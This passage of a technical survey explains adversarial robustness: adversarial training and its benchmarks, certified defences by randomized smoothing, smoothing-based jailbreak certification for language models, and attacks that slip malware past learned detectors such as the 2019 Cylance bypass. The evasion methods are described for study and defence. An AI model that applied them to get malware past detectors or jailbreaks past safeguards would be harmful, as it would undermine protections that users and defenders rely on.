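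Attacks made during training also have to be strong. At 8/255, the one-step attack FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can overfit to them, and it then has no resistance to PGD. The network also needs enough capacity, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The finished network still runs at normal speed. Training for longer can also make the network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to $\theta$) and then falls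 as training continues.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020 there were dozens of variants of adversarial training, and researchers tested their own. Testers can choose the wrong settings for PGD, especially the step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that need no tuning.

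Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled, then resume from the best image found so far. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Unlike the other three, it uses no gradients, so it is useful against networks whose gradients are misleading.

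One of the PGD versions uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a targeted form of a loss that Croce and Hein designed for networks with inflated logits, the problem behind defensive distillation:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 8 and the next two have 5 and 2. The loss is $-(8-5)/(8-2) = -0.5$. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the ordinary loss has a gradient that computers round to zero, but this one is still $-0.5$ and still has a usable slope.

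Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a "minimal test" for new defences and said it was not the ultimate attack.

A public leaderboard followed within months. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ran AutoAttack on every submitted model themselves. To keep the test meaningful, they accepted only models whose gradients are not zero almost everywhere, that always give the same output for the same image, and that don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules excluded most designs that mask gradients but also, as the organisers acknowledged, any good defence that uses randomness.

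Even with the rules, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest figure that any attack has produced. An add-on called MeanSparse shows why it needs one. MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and removes small deviations of its internal values from their averages. RobustBench lists three CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks for which both the original and the modified version can be compared:

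| Network that MeanSparse modifies | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the add-on seems to improve each of the three networks by one or two points. Under the adapted attack, which uses BPDA to get a gradient through the add-on, all three do slightly worse than they did without the add-on. The correction was much larger for a 2021 defence based on differential equations, which fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked its underlying network and used the resulting images against the full defence. RobustBench's organisers write that adaptive tests "cannot be standardized by definition" and treat them as a complement to AutoAttack.

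A fixed test is most informative about the plain networks it was designed for. For those, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* found that BETA, an attack based on a different formulation of the problem, gave about the same results as AutoAttack. But testers can't determine from AutoAttack alone how far its figure is from the true one, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They also found that the rankings depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, the chosen limit on the size of the change to an input. When they varied it, all ten ImageNet models in their test moved by at least two places, so a leaderboard at one value of $\varepsilon$ can't show which model would hold up best against a slightly larger change.

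### From 44% to 74%

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard covers the whole history of the method. These entries mark its main advances, each with its lowest known robust accuracy.

| Year | Main change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | PGD at every training step (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
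| 2019 | A loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the improvement came from extra training data. The 2020 design reached 65.87% with extra photographs, while the same type of network trained by the same group without them reached 57.14%. Later teams ran out of suitable photographs and used image generators instead.

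The 2024 model was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) also listed it first in June. Wang reported 76.4% after replacing the model's final layer with one that compares distances. That test was lighter, using a quarter of the images and 40 attack steps, so the figure does not belong in the table. Wang acknowledges that the new layer also masks gradients, and given the history of MeanSparse, it seems wise to wait for someone else to attack it. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the record may have stood for two years partly because fewer people are trying to beat it.

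### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wanted to know whether more computation would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each, using image generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which for perfect synthetic images is

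$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain if both could grow without limit.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, the team trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and scored 71.59%, about a point higher than the earlier model. Their record of 73.71% required more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

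On the fitted curve, accuracy levels off near 90%. The team estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used to set the record. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude could be badly wrong, and a better training method would change the curve. Still, running the present method on more machines is unlikely to solve the problem.

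The team then examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the record model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, then a leading language model, tried to classify them. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right and was confident. By that standard, 727 of the images were invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly matched their labels. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

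If people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three raters, all of whom worked on the project. The human result also means that a limit of 8/255, which is supposed to ensure that an image still shows the same thing, sometimes fails to do so for images of 32 by 32 pixels. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would have to give some answers that people would call wrong.

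Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap remains about 17 points, so the invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than humans.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training makes a network worse at classifying unaltered images. Mądry's network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Papers on robust models seldom report the accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel collected it for all 186 models on RobustBench. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

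| Dataset and limit | Models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of the same or similar design | Ten most robust models, behind the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |

The comparison with similar designs more fairly measures how much adversarial training itself reduces performance, because many robust models use older types of network. It is also less precise, because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design of about half the models and used the figure for a related design instead.

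Some of this loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019, as Bunzel recounts, that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict in principle. Faint patterns in an image can help to predict its class, and an ordinary network uses them. If an attacker can reverse such a pattern within the limit on changes to the image, a robust network has to ignore it and loses the accuracy it added. But the trade-off is not fixed. Between 2018 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 models gained about 30 points of robust accuracy and more than six points of ordinary accuracy, mostly thanks to extra data.

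Defenders can also choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. The loss introduced in 2019 adds a penalty for how far an attack can shift the network's output, and giving the penalty more weight increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. MixedNUTS instead blends the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. It scores 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the record model. Researchers are still trying to reduce the trade-off. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine earlier attempts, all from the past five years. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes another add-on for robust networks and again reports a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

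Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks come. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and, if it is like other ordinary models, practically none under attack. The record robust model scores 5.8 points lower on unaltered images and 73.7 points higher under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about one input in 1,300. A photo-sorting service is probably below that threshold, while a filter that people constantly try to evade is probably above it.

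### Changes the network did not train on

The training gives no reason to expect protection against changes outside the set permitted by the formula at the start of this section, though some protection does carry over. Mądry's network for handwritten digits, trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, also resisted many attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the per-pixel limit was raised slightly above 0.3.

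In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid clearly visible, semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and retrained three ImageNet classifiers with the patterns on half of the training images. The retrained networks were robust to patterns of new shapes but not to patterns in new colours. Six people who classified such images got more than 93% right even when the patterns were at their most opaque.

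Larger models and datasets offer some general protection without special training, but this protection grows slowly with scale. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the attack altered them. The rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13 for every tenfold increase in model size. These attacks were static, and adaptive ones would succeed more often.

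*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) compared the effects of several kinds of image change on the models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, including shifts in position and semantic changes such as colour. Robust accuracy against the worst kind was 23.5 points lower than the average over all kinds. This figure comes from one independent researcher's testing tool and deserves less weight than the leaderboard's figures, but it fits older evidence. A 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which Talluri summarises, ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. Defenders can train on several kinds of change together, but each one adds computation, and they can include only the kinds they have thought of.

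### How well the gains have held up

The best argument for adversarial training is its record under attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy on adversarial inputs in 2017 and invited others to break their network. After years of better attacks, the leaderboard lists their method at 44.04%. Over the same period, most rival defences lost nearly all their accuracy when properly attacked. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that adversarial training was one of the few approaches nobody had defeated, and later leaderboard entries have mostly kept their scores too. Attackers without access to the network do even worse, and Mądry's network kept 64.2% accuracy when PGD worked from a separately trained copy.

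There is some doubt about the record score. Bartoldson's group trained the record model with the 2019 balancing loss, and Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who found that this loss can itself mask gradients under some training settings. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack should detect severe masking, and no one has yet reported a lower score for the model.

A security engineer would object more to how limited the protection is than to its durability. When attacks are limited to changes that most people would barely notice, the best network still gets 26% of test images wrong. An attacker with ten random images to try has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. A real attacker also doesn't have to stay within the defender's limits, and can rotate the picture, tint it or put a sticker on the object. The 73.71% accuracy under attack isn't guaranteed even for the kind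 of change the network trained on, because PGD only approximated the inner maximum during training and AutoAttack only approximated it in the test.

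## Randomized smoothing, a defence with a proof

The robust accuracy reported for adversarial training depends on which attacks the testers tried. Randomized smoothing removes that dependence. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs a classifier on each copy, and takes a majority vote of the labels. The defender then uses the vote to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Earlier papers had proposed the technique, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote alone.

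### What a proof would settle

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a position paper by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), describes the history of defences as a game of cat and mouse, in which an attacker needs only one method that the defender overlooked. Within its limits, a certificate ends this game because it covers every input in a given range, whatever method the attacker uses. If no change shorter than 0.5 can alter an answer, even an attack that nobody has invented yet can't find such a change.

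Cryptographers prove security in a similar way. They define what the attacker can do, assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve, and show that a successful attack would solve it. Smoothing's guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every parameter of the network. It does require a limit on the size of the change, noise that the attacker can't predict, and software that does what the theorem describes. The software can fail even when the mathematics is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a provable method for protecting individuals in published statistics, where researchers found attacks that exploit how computers round numbers.

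### From votes to a radius

Take any classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

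$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. An attacker limited to this radius could change 100 pixel values by 16 brightness steps each. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius.

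### The idea of the proof

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points centred on $x$. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and $f$ gives the same answers in the overlap. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that this is why the bound holds for any model.

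The attacker does best if the points that $f$ labels A lie where the moved cloud is thinnest. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about telling two distributions apart, shows that the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with class A on one side and class B on the other. For 90% of the original cloud to fall on the A side, the boundary must lie $1.28\sigma$, or 0.64, from the centre. If the attacker moves the centre 0.3 towards the boundary, 75% of the cloud is still on the A side. If the attacker moves it 0.64, exactly half the cloud is on the A side and the vote is tied. No real network can do worse than this, so A keeps its majority under any change shorter than 0.64.

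The flat boundary also shows that the formula can't be improved without more information about the network. For any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

### How sampling limits the radius

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
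2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and set $p_B$ to one minus that bound.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that $p_A$ is 1. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.001. The largest radius the procedure can return is therefore

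$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With 100,000 copies, the bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993 and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the maximum radius is $3.2\sigma$, and reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. In practice, a defender who wants a larger radius has to use more noise, which hides more of the image.

The error chance per certificate can be reduced from one in a thousand to the $2^{-128}$ that cryptographers demand. With the same 100,000 copies, this lowers the maximum certified radius only from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.1\sigma$.

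### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of sampling error.

The base classifier must recognise very noisy images, which an ordinary one can't do. In 2019 Cohen's group trained theirs on noisy photographs. Many later systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The proof still applies because it assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be the denoiser and classifier combined. But the denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and distorts the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searched for the noise that caused the most harmful distortions, much as PGD searches for adversarial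 examples, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) instead trained a single network to give matching internal representations of an image at different noise levels.

| Work | Test images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
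| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 64% in the last row comes from only 100 test images, so it could be off by about nine points either way. The two 2025 papers also tested the same earlier denoising method with different classifiers, and got 54% and 41.4% at radius 1.0. The rows are therefore weak evidence about which 2025 method is better, though both score well above the 2019 work.

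Each entry uses the noise level that suits its radius. The 2019 classifier that certified 12% of images at radius 3.0 got only 44% of unaltered images right, compared with 67% for the one tuned to radius 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduced this conflict by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image. An attacker might then make a small change that switches the noise level and invalidates the comparison of the two clouds. The method therefore also smooths the network that chooses $\sigma$, and certifies only the distance within which both that choice and the final answer stay fixed. On CIFAR-10 it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 15.7% relative to earlier methods of this kind, and used about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

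### The cost of each certificate

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that at that rate, the 50,000 images of the validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. The 2025 single-network method cut the time per image to 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies of the image, but was slightly less accurate.

Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen's classifier took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained 12% of the time. An attacker can make it abstain more often, even where the certificate rules out a wrong answer. In the example above, a change of 0.6 is inside the certified radius but can reduce the majority from 90% to 53%, and 100 copies are too few to reliably distinguish 53% from a tie.

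Some faster methods weaken the proof. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the network runs with a formula and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The formula treats most of the network as linear near the image, but an attacker faces the real network. The resulting radius is only as reliable as that approximation, so the paper's accuracy figures don't belong in the table above.

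### Bounding the network layer by layer

The other main way to get a proof is to analyse the network itself. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every number in the network, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer. The calculation takes a single pass through the network and needs no sampling.

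Interval arithmetic produces ranges that are too wide. Suppose two numbers in a layer both equal the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this accumulate with depth. Exact methods avoid them by searching through all the cases, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. An international competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools of these kinds by success rate and running time on specified hardware. It leaves out smoothing, so a defender can't use its rankings to choose between smoothing and these tools.

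Training can make a network easier to verify, but this greatly reduces its accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists interval-trained CIFAR-10 networks with a certified accuracy of about 35% when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. One of them has a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.4%, so its bounds are almost exact. But it classifies only 48.9% of unaltered images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network classifies 73.71% correctly even under attack.

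A cruder layer-by-layer bound works on much larger networks. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs, and the product of the layers' constants bounds the whole network. If each of 32 layers could double a distance, the bound would be $2^{32}$, which is useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds a network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations. The network's constant is at most 1, so the top class's lead over the others directly gives a certified radius.

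LipNeXt has up to 2 billion parameters, against 86 million for the earlier ImageNet networks of this kind in the paper's comparison. It certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0, up from 14.2% for an earlier design, and classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. Smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at that radius, but LipNeXt needs only one run per image and its certificates have no sampling error.

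### What the certificate leaves out

If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph equally, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 covers less than one brightness step per value. A radius of 3.0 covers only two steps, half the 4/255 limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other distances, but according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting the Gaussian radius this way is still the best smoothing offers for per-pixel limits. A small rotation of the picture can change its pixel values by more than any of these radii.

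A certificate also applies to only one input and doesn't show that the classifier's answer is right. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. Every image would get a certificate, but the classifier would be nearly worthless. An adversarial example can also get a certificate if the attacker has moved it far enough into the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate can't show whether someone has tampered with an input.

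The certificate is still useful to a defender who knows the limit on how much an attacker can change an image. If the certified radius around a received image exceeds that limit, the original image would have got the same answer, so any tampering did not change the answer. This argument fails if the limit is unknown. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to work out where not to search, and advise showing them only to trusted users. Hiding them won't stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the certificates.

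### Certificates for language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small Gaussian change, so researchers have used random edits instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken. Its certificate assumes that the attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. Under that assumption, combinatorics gives the chance that the vote stops the attack.

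*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. Attack success falls gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping to zero at some $k$. The paper instead assumes that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, and estimates these numbers from known attacks. This is more realistic, but it gives up the main benefit of a proof. A new jailbreak in ordinary prose that still works with spelling mistakes would violate the assumption, so the certificate wouldn't cover it.

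*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead offers a guarantee against attacks that change a limited number of elements in the input. The system keeps the structural part of a prompt fixed, deletes random parts of the rest, and combines the results of many runs. In a simplified version, a request has 100 tokens and each run keeps a random 10. If an attacker changes three tokens, all three are deleted in 73% of runs. The change can affect at most 27% of the votes, so a refusal that wins more than 77% of them will keep its majority. A change to seven tokens reaches more than half the runs, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

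On Llama-3, a language model from Meta, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result was measured on particular attacks and is separate from the proof. The proof covers only requests that differ from a given request in a limited number of places, but a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) returns to Gaussian noise because its language model classifies numerical measurements of network traffic. It reports that accuracy under attack was always above the certified accuracy. However, the certificate covered changes with a total $\ell_2$ length of up to 0.15, while the attacks could change each attacked measurement by that much. Across nine measurements, this allows a total length of 0.45, three times what the certificate covers. The attacks were also generated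 on a substitute model and may have been weak, so surviving them doesn't extend the guarantee. For agents that read arbitrary text, the more promising guarantees come from limiting what the surrounding software lets the model do, as in CaMeL, an agent built to keep injected text from directing its actions.

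## Malware detectors and attackers who must keep the program working

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing both protect against changes up to a stated size, but malware authors can change as much of a file as they like, as long as it still runs and does its harm. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber used this freedom to get most of the malware they tried past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network.

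### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT reduced each program file to 7,000 numbers, called features, which recorded properties such as the file's date and number of sections. Its neural network used these features to compute a score between −1,000 for the most malicious files and +1,000 for the most harmless. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at Skylight Cyber took apart a copy of the product on their own computers and found a group of features that strongly influenced the score and were easy to change. An attacker could leave the malicious code unchanged and add inert content that the network associated with popular, harmless software. Skylight guessed that this bias arose when Cylance retrained the network to correct false positives on a well-known program.

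The researchers tried this on 384 malicious files. Over 83% evaded detection, and many scores moved from about −900 to 900, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. A stronger version of the attack raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. Skylight also ran altered files on machines with the product installed, and the product stopped none of them. In Cylance's internal tests, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort to succeed at either rate.

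Skylight published the bypass without warning BlackBerry, which owned Cylance. Three days later BlackBerry (2019) disputed that the bypass was "universal" and announced a fix that added checks for tampered features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected the fix to stop the published bypass, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" allowed other bypasses.

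In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) described a test the company had requested from SE Labs, an independent testing firm. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and others, and the updated product caught every sample. The announcement didn't give the number of samples or false positives. A day later, Skylight Cyber said the bypass still worked on the home edition, a separate product from the one SE Labs tested.

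### Changing features and changing files

If attackers could set a detector's features directly, their task would be much like altering the pixels of an image. But they have a program, and they can change its features only by editing it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what this difference implies. Let $z$ be the program and $\varphi$ the step that extracts its features, so that $x = \varphi(z)$. An edit $T$ then gives

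$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ is everything else that the edit changes along the way. Suppose an attacker wants an app to have a feature that is typical of harmless apps, such as a certain kind of settings screen. The code for that screen needs other code to work, which has features of its own, and some of those may look suspicious.

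With images, $\eta$ is zero, and an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels. Feature extraction for programs usually can't be reversed or differentiated, so the attacker has to search among edits to the program itself and check how each one changes the detector's score.

The size limit $\varepsilon$ also loses its purpose. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its harm, and nobody compares it with the original. Pierazzi and colleagues replace the size limit with four constraints that an attacker must satisfy together.

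| Constraint | Small-change attack on an image | Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Any pixel, within the range of valid values | Adding code, never removing it |
| Preserved meaning | The change stays within a size limit | The app behaves the same when it runs |
| Plausibility | The same size limit | The added code comes from real apps, and the result installs and starts |
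| Robustness to preprocessing | Usually not considered | The change survives tools that delete redundant code |

The attack was tested on DREBIN, a detector that adds up one weight for each feature an app has, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that caps the size of every weight so that an attacker has to change more features. With the experiment's cap of 0.25, lowering a score by 2 requires changing at least eight features.

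Excluding apps that crashed the code-editing software, the attack evaded both detectors every time. Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but a single piece of borrowed code can add many. The finished apps differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded the ordinary detector, and editing an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Counting changed features had made Sec-SVM look much harder to evade than it was.

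The hardening also raised the share of unaltered malware that went undetected from 10% to 31%. Of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. Part of the increase may reflect where each detector set its threshold for calling an app malicious. The researchers had tuned Sec-SVM to lose at most 2% on AUC, which measures performance across all possible thresholds.

### Features that are costly to alter

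A defender can make evasion harder by relying on features that an attacker can't easily change. BlackBerry did this by removing the most easily altered features. Skylight had noted that altering many of the others would take work specific to each program. But easily altered features may still help catch malware from the many authors who don't bother to change them. BlackBerry published no figures on how much detection it gave up.

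Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, recommend the same approach for machine-learning systems in general, after examining deployed systems with millions of users. They also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. A service could therefore stop answering someone who keeps sending suspicious inputs. That works for a detector that runs only on the defender's servers, but it wouldn't have stopped Skylight, which had a copy of the product and could test files on it in private.

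### Detectors whose score cannot fall

The attacks on Cylance and DREBIN both worked by adding harmless-looking content. A monotonic detector rules this out. If $h$ is the score for maliciousness, the designer requires that

$$x_i \le x'_i \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad h(x) \le h(x') .$$

Adding a feature can then never lower the score. In a detector that adds up weights, this means no weight is negative.

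Suppose a detector flags every file that scores above 2, and code that records keystrokes adds 3. An ordinary detector might subtract 0.5 for each feature typical of games, so an attacker could add three such features to lower the score to 1.5 and avoid being flagged. A monotonic detector never lowers the score when a feature is added, so the file stays at 3 or more. Like a certificate from randomized smoothing, this guarantee covers every attack of a given kind, but it holds for additions of any size. It depends on the choice of features, though. If one feature were the proportion of suspicious code in a file, an attacker could lower it by padding the file.

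The main drawback of monotonic detectors is false positives. A legitimate program for keyboard shortcuts records keystrokes, as some malware does, and none of its other features can lower its score. Pierazzi and colleagues cite 2018 work by Incer and colleagues, who built monotonic detectors for Windows malware. These had many false positives, caught 13% less malware on average, and needed people to select suitable features by hand. False positives matter a great deal because most files are harmless. If a company receives a million harmless files and 100 malicious ones, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms, at least 100 for every real detection.

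The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who rewrite the malicious part itself. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest starting from a harmless app and adding as little malicious code as possible. A monotonic detector would catch the result only if that small amount of code scored high enough by itself.

### Adversarial training on working files

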